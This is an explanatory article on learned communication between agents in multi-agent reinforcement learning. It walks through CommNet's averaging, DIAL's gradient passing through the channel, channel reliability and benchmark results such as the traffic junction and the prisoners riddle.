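# Learned communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning: CommNet, DIAL and TarMAC, and what they need from identities and channels

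## Teams that see only part of the world and learn to send messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In learned communication, a branch of this field, the programs also learn what to send one another, and the messages acquire their meaning during training. Three methods gave the subject its present form. In CommNet, every program receives the average of the others' messages. DIAL uses the receiver's error to train the sender. In TarMAC, receivers weight messages by relevance.

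A traffic problem shows why messages help. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) tested CommNet on a road junction drawn on a 14 × 14 grid. Each car follows a route and sees only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. At every time step, it either moves one cell forward ("gas") or stays put ("brake"). Suppose one car comes from the south and another from the west, each two cells short of where their routes cross. Neither can see the other. If both choose gas, they become diagonal neighbours and can see each other, but they must then choose again at the same moment, and if both choose gas again, they collide.

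The penalty for a collision is 10 points. At each step, a car also loses 0.01 points for every step since it arrived, so two cars that sat still for a whole run of 40 steps would lose about 16 points between them, more than the collision penalty. One car should go and the other should wait, and the cars could use a message sent a step earlier to decide which goes.

Engineers used to write agents' messages by hand. In robot soccer, for instance, they had the robots broadcast their position and their distance from the ball. A few early projects let agents learn the content of their messages on small problems. In 2016, CommNet and DIAL used deep neural networks to learn message content. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced DIAL.

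### The formal setting

Each car is an agent, a learned decision-maker that receives observations, picks actions and may send messages. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps the observations and messages it has received to its next action. The reward is a number the environment returns after each step. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end state or a step limit. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

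The cars also face partial observability, meaning that each sees only part of the state of the environment. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that an agent that cannot tell two states apart may behave identically in both, even where the best actions differ. For example, to a car two cells away, an empty crossing looks the same as one that another car is about to enter.

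The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions taken there. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model by nine elements, which the junction can illustrate.

| Element | Symbol | At the junction |
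|---|---|---|
| Agents | $I$ | The cars |
| States, with a distribution over starting states | $S$ | Where every car is, its route and how long ago it arrived |
| Actions of each agent | $A_i$ | Gas or brake |
| Transition function | $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and all the cars' actions |
| Reward function | $R$ | Collision and waiting penalties, added into one number for the team |
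| Observations of each agent | $\Omega_i$ | Its own position and route, and the 3 × 3 block around it |
| Observation function | $O$ | The probability of each observation, given the actions and the state they lead to |
| Horizon | $H$ | 40 steps |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | How much later rewards count against earlier ones |

A solution is a joint policy: one local policy per agent, each mapping that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. A policy that uses only the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history, but using the history makes the number of possible joint policies enormous. Amato calculates that four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, acting for ten steps, have roughly 10 to the power of 23.5 million joint policies. Learning methods improve a network gradually to find a good policy,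 without searching every joint policy for the best one.

Messages enter as an extra set of choices. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, extended the Dec-POMDP with an alphabet of messages and a price for sending each one. The alphabet includes a null message, which costs nothing and stands for silence. Each agent then has two policies, one for acting and one for communicating, and each step runs in a fixed order: act, observe, send. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, give the version usual in work on learned messages:

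$m_i = f_i(o_i, h_i)$, $\quad c_i = g_i(\{m_j\})$, $\quad a_i \sim \pi_i(o_i, c_i)$

Agent $i$ uses a function $f$ to turn its observation $o_i$ and internal memory $h_i$ into a message $m_i$. It uses a second function $g$ to combine the messages it receives from other agents into a single summary $c_i$, then draws its action from a policy that takes $o_i$ and $c_i$ as input. Much of the difference between CommNet and TarMAC is in $g$. DIAL contributes a way to train $f$.

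If messages are instant, noiseless and carry no penalty, every agent should send everything it observes at every step, and the team can then act as a single agent. Amato credits this result to Pynadath and Tambe. Goldman and Zilberstein similarly proved that when a team's combined observations reveal the full state and every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than sending raw observations. The result fails when penalties differ. Two robots that cannot see each other and want to meet on a grid may do better to send one coordinate, or their distance from an agreed landmark, if that carries a smaller penalty than sending a full position. In practice, sending everything is usually too much for the channel or the learner, so agents have to learn what to leave out.

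Goldman and Zilberstein also assumed, for simplicity, that messages arrive instantly and that the agents already share a language. In learned communication, the agents start training without a shared language, but most work still assumes that messages arrive instantly.

### Training together, acting apart

DIAL uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, one algorithm has full access to every agent, and information can pass between agents without limit. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations and the messages it receives through the channel. Foerster and colleagues give the example of robots that train together in a simulator before deployment.

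Amato compares this regime with two others. Under centralised execution, a controller picks everyone's actions, which requires fast and perfect communication throughout and becomes unwieldy as the team grows. Under decentralised training, each agent learns alone, with no prior coordination. The mixed regime is the most common, and Amato lists as one of its advantages that the agents need no communication after training. Teams with learned messages lose that advantage. Their execution is still decentralised in the sense that no central controller picks their actions, but their policies were trained with messages and may do badly without them.

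Most such teams use parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one network and differ only in their inputs and memory. This reduces the number of parameters to learn and lets every agent's experience improve the same network. It suits agents of the same kind, with matching observations and actions. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) states that matching agents will "behave identically", and this symmetry is a drawback when the task needs them to do different things.

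The usual remedy is to give the network an agent index, a number or code for the agent it is controlling. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common form, which appends to each observation a string of zeros with a single one in the agent's own position. Two cars running the same network can then follow a rule such as "the lower number goes first". The network also receives each car's location at the junction, so the rule "the car from the south goes first" would work equally well to break the tie.

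### One reward or several

So far the cars have shared one reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues call such a system fully cooperative and conclude that no agent can raise its own return without raising everyone else's. A car therefore gains nothing by misreporting its position. The cars still have to coordinate. The car from the south needs information that another car is coming, and both cars need a convention that gives each signal the same meaning. If a "1" means "I am going" to the sender and "you go" to the receiver, both cars go and crash, even though the message was honest.

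Conventions are hard to reach by trial and error because sender and receiver have to find the same code at about the same time. Foerster and colleagues explain that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, training discourages the sender from sending it again.

Agents with mixed motives have separate rewards that partly agree and partly conflict. Getting them to help one another is a problem of cooperation, and it is difficult because of their incentives. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with two agents collecting resources on a grid. Under a shared reward, the best plan is to divide the resources to finish the job quickly. Under individual rewards, an agent may do better to take the resource nearest its partner first and leave those closest to itself for later, even though the job then takes longer. At the junction,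 suppose each car were penalized only for its own delays and collisions. A car would then benefit from sending "I am not stopping" whether or not it was true, so the other car would have reason to doubt it. Even a flawless channel and a common code would not remove that doubt.

### What "fixed identity" and "repeated" can mean

"Fixed identity" can describe three separate facts about a team.

An identity can be an agent index that each network receives as input. The index lets copies of one network take different roles, but it contains no information about who else is on the team, and other agents don't have to be able to see it.

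An agent's partners may come from the same training run, in which case they share a protocol, a learned mapping from situations to messages and from messages to responses. Testing agents with the partners they trained with is called self-play, and testing them with partners from another run is called cross-play. Chen and colleagues describe failures in which independently trained agents could not understand each other's protocols, and they call learned protocols brittle when the team's composition changes. Numbering the agents does not fix this, because car 1 and car 2 will still crash if they learned opposite codes.

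Identity can also mean that agents can recognise a partner from one encounter to the next. That takes a stable mark that others can see and a memory that outlasts the encounter. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also built a game in which each round draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each agent sees only its own number. The agents have indices and trained together, but none of them can build on an earlier meeting with another. This may matter little when agents share a reward, but it matters more when their interests differ, because an agent can answer a broken promise only if it knows who broke it.

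"Repeated" is ambiguous too. It can mean many rounds within one episode, or many meetings with the same partner. The junction task has many rounds, with 40 steps per episode, so a car whose message is lost can often send another at the next step. A one-shot encounter can also last many rounds, as long as the agents will not meet again or could not tell if they did. Training adds far more repetition, with each model in the junction experiments going through about 8.6 million episodes. Conventions form through this repetition and are stored in the network's weights, but the cars keep no record of particular other cars.

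### What a reliable channel provides

The channel is whatever carries messages between agents. Its reliability depends on delivery, timing, capacity and content, and any one of these can fail without the others failing. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026), a test suite for cooperating agents, has adjustable settings for such failures.

- Delivery means that a message sent is a message received. The usual measure is the message loss rate, the share of sent messages that never reach their receiver. Bansal and Gangwani put typical losses on wireless links between robots at 5–30%, and their tests go up to 80%. A lost message may also look to the receiver exactly like a deliberate silence, which is awkward if the agents have learned to read something into silence.
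- Timing means that a message is still true when it arrives. At a delay of 500 milliseconds, the top of the tested range, agents act on observations 10 to 15 steps old. Clocks that drift apart, or a picture of the other agents that nobody refreshes, have a similar effect.
- Capacity is how much fits through the channel. Four agents that each send their full 20 × 20 grid to all the others use 153,600 bits per step in the test suite. DIAL's designers, by contrast, worked with a narrow channel for discrete messages.
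- Uncorrupted content means that what arrives is what the sender sent. Noise can alter a message and an attacker can replace it. Messages can also run together, so that the receiver gets their sum and cannot tell who sent what; a fault in the channel then becomes a loss of identity. A faithful channel does not help if the sender's own sensors were wrong, a case that Bansal and Gangwani test separately.

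Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that most methods still assume communication is instantaneous, reliable and unlimited in bandwidth. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists work on delayed messages under "niche approaches". The assumption of an ideal channel goes back to the founding systems. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, observe that CommNet can in principle run as separate copies of its network, one for each agent, but only if each agent can communicate instantaneously with all the others.

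## CommNet: every agent hears the average of the others

CommNet treats a whole team as one large neural network that takes in all the agents' observations and outputs their actions. Inside the network, agents are connected only through averages. Sukhbaatar and colleagues base this design on full cooperation. If every agent receives the same reward regardless of its contribution, separate controllers trained for that reward amount to parts of a single controller.

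### From observation to action

At each time step, a team of $J$ agents goes through four stages:

1. An encoder $r$ turns agent $j$'s observation $s_j$ into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_j^0 = r(s_j)$. The agent's communication vector $c_j^0$ starts at zero, because nobody has sent anything yet.
2. A module $f^i$, itself a small neural network, computes a new hidden state from the old one and the communication vector: $h_j^{i+1} = f^i(h_j^i, c_j^i)$.
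3. The agents broadcast their new hidden states, and each receives the mean of the others': $c_j^{i+1} = \left(\sum_{k \neq j} h_k^{i+1}\right) / (J-1)$.
4. After $K$ passes through the modules, a decoder $q$ turns $h_j^K$ into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action at random from these probabilities.

The mean in stage 3 is the $g$ of the general formula given earlier. CommNet has no separate message function $f$, because each agent sends the same hidden state that leads to its action. The module $f^i$ is different from the $f$ in that formula.

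Sukhbaatar and colleagues used $K = 2$ for their feed-forward networks, which have no memory between time steps. The first module runs on a communication vector of zero, so by these equations only one round of averaging reaches the decoder. In their recurrent networks, time steps replace communication steps. Each agent receives one average of the others' previous hidden states per time step, so a warning takes effect one step after the event.

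Suppose three cars have single-number hidden states of 2, 4 and 6. For each car, let the module subtract the average of the other two states from the car's own state and replace any negative result with zero.

| Car | Hidden state | Average of the others | New hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3, so 0 |
| 2 | 4 | (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| 3 | 6 | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

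If the decoder has learned to output "gas" for a positive state and "brake" for zero, car 3 goes and the other two wait. Car 3 cannot tell from its average which car sent which state, since it would also have received a 3 if the other two states had been 3 and 3, or 0 and 6.

### Order and team size

When the module is one linear layer followed by a nonlinear function $\sigma$, stage 2 becomes $h_j^{i+1} = \sigma(H^i h_j^i + C^i c_j^i)$. The matrix $H^i$ weights the agent's own state, and $C^i$ weights the average. Stacking all the hidden states into one long vector $\mathbf{h}^i$ gives $\mathbf{h}^{i+1} = \sigma(T^i \mathbf{h}^i)$, where

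$$T^i = \begin{pmatrix} H^i & \bar{C}^i & \cdots & \bar{C}^i \\ \bar{C}^i & H^i & \cdots & \bar{C}^i \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ \bar{C}^i & \bar{C}^i & \cdots & H^i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{C}^i = \frac{C^i}{J-1}$$

In the example with three cars, $H$ is 1, $C$ is −1 and $\bar{C}$ is −½.

The diagonal blocks of $T$ are identical to one another, and so are the off-diagonal blocks. Reordering the agents therefore leaves $T$ unchanged. For any reordering $P$, $TP = PT$, so $\sigma(TP\mathbf{h}) = P\sigma(T\mathbf{h})$. The outputs follow the new order, but each agent's own output stays the same.

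The team can also grow without new weights. A fourth car adds a row and a column to $T$, made of the same $H$ and $C$, and the divisor rises from 2 to 3. If the new car's state is 4, car 3's average rises only from 3 to about 3.3, whereas a plain sum would rise from 6 to 10. Dividing keeps the network's input in the range it was trained on. It also dilutes each message. Among 20 cars, one car's warning has a weight of only one nineteenth in the average that each other car receives.

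Cars 2 and 4 now both have a state of 4, receive an average of 4 and end at 0. *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Barrett and Pretorius, 2022) describes a team as a graph, with agents as nodes and channels as edges, and shows that CommNet and many other methods amount to graph neural networks. It proves that in any such network, two agents with the same observation and equivalent places in the graph get the same output. If the task needs cars 2 and 4 to act differently, CommNet needs another way to distinguish them.

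Agents can be given different roles by an agent index or by chance. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a random string of bits and the agents exchange strings in one round. If all the strings differ, sorting them gives every agent a different role. CommNet already has some randomness, because its agents sample their actions.

Morris and colleagues measured the effect with four drones searching a field. Each drone sees only the ground beneath it and its own last action, and the team does best when the drones split up. When CommNet drones always took their most probable action, they needed 13.8 steps on average without an index and 9.6 with one. When they sampled their actions, the gap was smaller, with averages of 11.5 steps without an index and 9.8 with one. Sampling leads identical drones to make different moves by chance,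 and once each has observed its own move, their memories differ too.

How much information averaging loses depends on how the agents learn to encode their messages. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a label and asked it how many others had the same one. With three agents, 24 possible labels and messages of only 16 numbers, agents using CommNet's averaging still earned 99.3% of the maximum reward. In a smaller version, the agents had learned to place their messages along a curve on which almost every pair of messages has its own midpoint, so a receiver could work out the pair from the mean.

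With three labels, reward fell from 100% for 3 agents to 93% for 8, 56% for 16 and 38% for 24. Averaging is probably not the only cause, because the number of possible answers grows with the team, and reward also fell to 36% with a second method that weighted messages instead of averaging them equally.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a local version, in which an agent averages only over the set $N(j)$ of agents within range:

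$$c_j^{i+1} = \frac{\sum_{k \in N(j)} h_k^{i+1}}{|N(j)|}$$

When each agent hears only the average of nearby agents, the set it averages over changes as agents move. Averaging over fewer agents reduces the dilution in a large team, but information from farther away has to pass from agent to agent, one communication step at a time.

### Training by policy gradient

Nobody supplies the right messages or, at the junction, the right actions. The team plays an episode of $T$ steps. Write $R_t$ for the reward it collected from step $t$ onwards, $b_t$ for the network's own prediction of $R_t$, and $p_t$ for the probability the network gave to the actions the team took at step $t$. The training algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ by

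$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(R_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t \;-\; \alpha\,\nabla_\theta (R_t - b_t)^2\Big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The first term is the policy gradient. It makes an action more probable if the team then did better than predicted, and less probable if it did worse. The second term improves the prediction, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.03.

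The same update also improves the messages. The average is differentiable, and a small change in one car's hidden state changes every other car's communication vector by $1/(J-1)$ of that amount. If car 3 brakes too late, the correction passes back from its action, through the average it received, to the weights that produced the hidden states of cars 1 and 2. This works only because the messages are continuous. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained a team that sent discrete symbols. A choice between symbols has no derivative, so that team had to learn what to send by trial and error.

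### The traffic junction

The standard map is the four-way junction on a 14 × 14 grid described earlier. At every time step, a new car enters from each direction with a set probability, up to a limit of 10 cars on the grid. Each car gets one of three routes at random, keeps to the right and leaves the grid at its destination. It observes the ID, location and route of every car in the 3 × 3 block around it, itself included, and it can send messages to all the cars on the grid. The team's reward at time $t$ is

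$$r(t) = -10\,C^t - 0.01\sum_{i=1}^{N^t}\tau_i$$

where $C^t$ is the number of collisions, $N^t$ the number of cars and $\tau_i$ the time since car $i$ arrived. Cars that collide simply drive on, but a single collision within the 40 steps makes the episode a failure. A slow crossing without a collision counts as a success.

The easy map has two one-way roads on a 7 × 7 grid and at most 5 cars. The hard map has four connected junctions on an 18 × 18 grid, with 8 entry points, 7 routes from each and at most 20 cars. Training started with light traffic. On the standard map, the probability of a car arriving stayed at 0.05 for the first 100 of the 300 training epochs, rose to 0.2 over the next 100 and then stayed there.

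The table gives failure rates in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over five training runs. The first three columns are for the standard map with feed-forward, simple recurrent and LSTM modules. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network built to retain information for longer. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used feed-forward modules on the easy map and simple recurrent ones on the hard map.

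| Team | Feed-forward | Recurrent | LSTM | Easy map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 15.8 ± 12.5 | 26.9 ± 6.0 |
| Discrete symbols | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.1 ± 2.4 | 28.2 ± 5.7 |
| Fully connected | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | – | – |
| CommNet | 2.2 ± 0.6 | 7.6 ± 1.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 22.5 ± 6.1 |
| CommNet, local range | – | – | – | – | 21.1 ± 3.4 |

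On the standard map, messages cut failures from 9.4% to 1.6% with LSTM modules and from 20.6% to 2.2% with feed-forward ones. The fully connected team is a single network in which every agent's state feeds into every action through separate weights. It did worse than CommNet despite having all the information that CommNet has. A conference reviewer of the paper by Sukhbaatar and colleagues found this odd and suspected that the network had too many parameters to train well. If so, part of CommNet's lead comes from sharing weights.

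On the hard map, CommNet failed 22.5% of the time, compared with 26.9% without messages, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Later experiments in *TarMAC* (2018) found a similarly small gain on this map, from 74.1% success without messages to 78.9% with CommNet. TarMAC itself reached 97.1%, so better communication can help much more there.

Messages matter most when the cars can see little. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that CommNet still succeeded 90% of the time when the cars could not see one another. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) repeated the test on all three maps with cars that observed only their own location, route and last action. On the standard map, the success rate rose from 3.4% without messages to 54.3% with CommNet. On the hard map, where traffic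 is thinner, it rose only from 47.0% to 50.2%.

The junction is still used as a benchmark, for example in *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), but CommNet's score on it varies widely between implementations. For CommNet without vision, Singh and colleagues reported 93.0% on the easy map, while *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) reported only 31.2 ± 19.2% on that map and 77.0% on the harder, standard one. The 31.2% is probably a result of poor training, since CommNet scored higher on the harder map in the same paper. A low score for CommNet in a comparison table is therefore weak evidence against averaging.

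Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested CommNet in a combat game between two teams of five on a 15 × 15 grid. Each fighter has three health points and can hit only enemies in adjacent cells. The opponents are scripted bots that share everything any of them sees. With LSTM modules, CommNet won 49.5 ± 12.6% of battles, against 44.3 ± 0.4% without messages. With feed-forward modules, it won 44.5 ± 13.4%, against 34.2 ± 1.3%. CommNet's results varied too much across the five runs to show clearly that messages helped. The advantage is clearer when each fighter sees a 5 × 5 block, where CommNet won 73.0 ± 0.7%, against 60.5 ± 2.1% without messages.

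### What the cars sent

Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded each car's hidden state at the junction and the message it contributed to the other cars' next states, which is the hidden state multiplied by $C$. The hidden states varied widely, but most of the messages were near zero, so $C$ had filtered out most of what the cars broadcast. The researchers suggest that the shared channel caused this, since no signal stands out when many strong ones are averaged.

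The remaining messages fell into distinct clusters. To interpret three of them, the researchers ran the junction with only two cars and recorded both cars' positions whenever one braked. Messages in each of these clusters came from a car in one or two particular places, and coincided with the other car braking where the two might otherwise have collided. On each of the four approaches, cars sent their strongest signals from one cell. Cars coming from the left never gave way. The cars had in effect learned a right-of-way rule based on location.

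### What CommNet assumes

Agents must exchange messages in synchronized rounds, and every message must arrive before any agent acts. This is because each agent needs the average of all the other agents' hidden states to compute its own next state. Another reviewer of the paper called this "an important restriction in practice". With recurrent modules, agents need only one round per time step, but the equations still have no term for late or missing messages.

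The channel must also be wide enough for a whole hidden state, which was 50 numbers in the junction and combat tasks. Canesse and colleagues point out that when an agent sends the same vector it uses to choose its action, shrinking the message also leaves less information for that choice.

All agents share one set of weights, and in the junction and combat tasks each observation includes a unique ID. The junction results don't seem to depend on the ID. When Morris and colleagues added IDs to a version of CommNet without them, success on the standard map went from 76% to 79%, with margins of error of more than 30 points on both figures. The cars can already be told apart by their locations. IDs matter more in the game with a pool of 500 agents, where nothing else distinguishes one agent from another.

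CommNet also assumes a shared reward, which may limit its performance even when the agents benefit from cooperating. A car that crossed safely gets the same penalty as the two that crashed, which misleads the update to its weights. Singh and colleagues trained a variant in which each car learns from its own delays and collisions. In the junction task, they kept all messages switched on, so the reward was the main difference from CommNet. Without vision, the success rate rose from 54.3% to 89.3% on the standard map and from 50.2% to 72.4% on the hard one.

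These requirements are in tension with the claim by Sukhbaatar and colleagues that agents "can leave or join the swarm at any time step". The junction partly supports the claim, since cars enter and leave throughout an episode and the average adjusts, but the set-up limits their number. The sample commands in a copy of the training code, JangoAI's *Communication Neural Network (CommNet)*, fix the number of agents at 10 for the standard map and 20 for the hard one. The IDs also set a limit because each has its own position in the input, so a network with ten ID positions has no room for an eleventh car. The researchers say that the type of agent can vary too, but they left that for future work.

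A reviewer asked whether new agents with random weights could join a trained team and learn alongside it. The paper describes no such experiment. A car that enters the junction halfway through an episode runs the same weights as the cars already there, so it already uses their communication protocol.

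## DIAL: training the sender with the receiver's error

CommNet's training method does not work on a channel that carries only bits, because a choice between 0 and 1 has no usable derivative. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) avoids this problem by sending real numbers during training and bits afterwards.

### Why trial and error rarely finds a code

A sender earns no reward for a message that the receiver cannot yet read, and a receiver gains nothing from listening until the messages depend on what the sender sees. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes how teams get stuck when the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver ignores them, since neither can do better by changing alone.

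This state can persist even when the symbols carry a little information about the situation, because that information may be too weak to act on. Suppose a car should brake whenever the chance of another car coming is above 20%, and that chance is 50% before any message. If a symbol moves the chance to 48% or 52%, the car should still brake, so it can ignore the symbol and the sender still learns nothing. Many training algorithms also reward random choices to encourage exploration, which pushes the symbols back towards noise.

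Eccles and colleagues tested this with a game in which one agent sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The other agent sees a second digit and must name the sum, and both earn 1 point if the answer is right. Agents that learned separately, from the reward alone, found a useful code in none of 50 runs. Adding a training term that favours sending different symbols in different situations led to success in 98% of runs. A term that favours different actions after different symbols worked in 88% of runs, and both terms together worked in all runs. Each term gets one agent to attach some meaning to the symbols, without specifying a code, and this gives the other agent something to learn from.

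### RIAL: a message is one more action

Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL with a simpler method of their own, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), which treats sending a message as an action like any other. RIAL uses deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts a Q-value for each action: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, and 5% of the time it picks one at random. Training compares the prediction with a target,

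$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q_{t+1}(a), \qquad \Delta Q_t = y_t - Q_t(a_t),$$

and changes the weights to reduce the squared error $(\Delta Q_t)^2$.

A RIAL network has one set of outputs for actions and another for messages. With 2 actions and 16 messages, it needs 18 outputs instead of the 32 required to score every combination. The network is recurrent and also receives the agent's own last action and message. The researchers had to switch off experience replay, the usual practice of training on stored episodes, because the other agents keep changing and old episodes become misleading.

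RIAL has two versions. In one, each agent trains its own network and treats the others as part of the environment. In the other, all agents share a network, and each receives its own index. Even with a shared network, the sender learns only what reward followed a message, not how the receiver used it.

### DIAL: the error crosses the channel

In DIAL, the message is a real number $m$ that the network outputs directly, with no Q-value of its own. During training, this output connects to the other agents' inputs at the next time step, so the whole team forms one network through which errors can travel:

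1. Agent $i$ takes in its observation, the messages sent at the previous step, its own last action, its memory and its index. It outputs Q-values for its actions and a message $m_t^i$.
2. A noise unit, described below, turns $m_t^i$ into the signal $\hat m_t^i$ that the other agents receive.
3. When the episode ends, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and computes each agent's error $\Delta Q$.
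4. For every message, it computes how the later errors would change if the signal had been slightly different:

$$\mu_t^i = \sum_{k \neq i}\left[\frac{\partial (\Delta Q_{t+1}^k)^2}{\partial \hat m_t^i} + \mu_{t+1}^k\,\frac{\partial \hat m_{t+1}^k}{\partial \hat m_t^i}\right]$$

5. It passes $\mu_t^i$ back through the noise unit to the weights that produced the message, and adjusts them to reduce the errors.

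The first term in the brackets is the effect on the receivers' next predictions. The second is the effect on the messages they send in turn, which lets a bit sent at the first step get credit for a reward at the fifth.

RIAL's error concerns only the message the agent chose, while DIAL's gradient gives a direction and size of change for every element of the message. DIAL also needs fewer outputs for a large vocabulary because it learns a binary code. It can represent 16 messages with 4 outputs, whereas RIAL needs 16 outputs.

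### The noise unit

The discretise/regularise unit, or DRU, has two modes:

$$\hat m = \begin{cases} \text{Logistic}(\mathcal{N}(m, \sigma)) & \text{in training} \\ \mathbb{1}\{m > 0\} & \text{in execution} \end{cases}$$

During training, DIAL's discretise/regularise unit adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the sender's real-valued message $m$, then maps the result to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. During execution, it adds no noise and outputs 1 if $m$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

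Foerster and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 2 in most experiments. If a sender outputs 0.5, the receiver would get 0.62 without noise. Noise of one standard deviation changes that to 0.18 or 0.92, depending on its direction, and about 40% of the time the noise makes the sender's output negative. If the sender outputs 6, noise of the same size gives 0.98 or 0.9997. Only strongly positive or negative outputs get through reliably, so training drives the messages into two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1, and replacing them with bits then changes little.

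When the researchers removed the noise, the messages stayed in the middle of the range. A real number can carry far more than one bit, and agents can learn to rely on the extra detail in training, which the threshold then removes in execution. The researchers measured this in a game where agents need four bits to report a digit. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and only one bit to send, agents encoded too much in the signal, and their score in execution fell to about 0.7 of their training score. With four bits to send, the score did not fall.

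The noise affects the code the agents learn, but it does not simulate message loss. Every message arrives in training, and in execution the bits arrive on time and exactly as sent. The receiver is therefore never trained on missing messages, and if its input records a missing bit as zero, it could not tell that bit from a 0 that was sent.

*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compared the DRU with four other ways to pass a gradient through a threshold. The simplest is the straight-through estimator, which sends hard bits even during training and computes the gradient as if the threshold were not there. In one test, five agents each received a number from 0 to 255 and had to say whether all five numbers were the same. Teams using the straight-through estimator averaged 4.97 correct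 answers out of 5 and came close to that after 5,000 training iterations. Teams using the DRU reached 4.60 and only began to improve after about 15,000 iterations, because the noise masked their early, weak messages. In a navigation task, the DRU did better, with an average return of −22.3 against −32.2 for the straight-through estimator.

The same researchers also tested a channel with a 50% chance of flipping one bit in a three-bit message. Teams of ten using the DRU learned codes that still worked when a bit was flipped, and averaged 9.90 correct answers, compared with 5.14 for teams using the straight-through estimator. All these teams had trained with the flips, so the result is little evidence of how a DIAL team would perform on a faulty channel it hadn't trained with.

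### A game in which the sender's signal cancels

Foerster and colleagues use a two-agent game to show what the receiver's error adds. Agent 1 sees a random digit $s_1$, either 0 or 1, and sends one bit. Agent 2 sees that bit and its own random digit $s_2$, then picks an action $a_2$, either 1 or 2. The reward is $(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}$, which is +1 when the exponent is even and −1 when it is odd.

Before the agents share a code, agent 2's action is right half the time, so agent 1's average reward is 0 whichever message it sends. RIAL predicts 0 for both messages, so on average there is no error to correct.

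For DIAL, suppose the receiver's untrained network also predicts 0, but its predictions shift slightly when the message changes. The push on the message is the slope of the prediction with respect to the message, multiplied by the receiver's error, which here equals the reward. The slopes in this table are invented for illustration.

| $s_2$ | $a_2$ | Reward if $s_1=0$ | Reward if $s_1=1$ | Slope | Push if $s_1=0$ | Push if $s_1=1$ |
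|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **0** | | **+0.125** | **−0.125** |

Even though the rewards cancel, the pushes raise agent 1's message when its digit is 0 and lower it when its digit is 1, which is the start of a code. The pushes would cancel too if all four slopes were equal, but random starting weights almost never make them equal.

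The argument is about averages. Individual rewards are still +1 or −1, so a RIAL team could develop a code by chance. The exact cancellation also depends on this kind of reward, and in other tasks RIAL may have more signal to learn from.

### Prisoners and digits

The first full test was a riddle about prisoners. Each day, the warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on, may flip the switch, and may announce that everyone has visited the room. The team gains 1 point for a correct announcement and loses 1 for a false one. The light is a one-bit channel that only the prisoner in the room can read, and it does not show who set it.

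Foerster and colleagues used three prisoners with 6 days and four prisoners with 10 days. On any day, a prisoner is outside the room, inside with the light on, or inside with it off. That makes $3^t$ possible histories after $t$ days, and each needs one of 4 responses (two actions times two light settings). Over ten days, one prisoner therefore has

$$4^{\,3 + 3^2 + \cdots + 3^{10}} = 4^{88{,}572}$$

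possible policies. The paper gives this as the size of the four-prisoner problem, but by its own formula four prisoners have $4^{354{,}288}$ joint policies.

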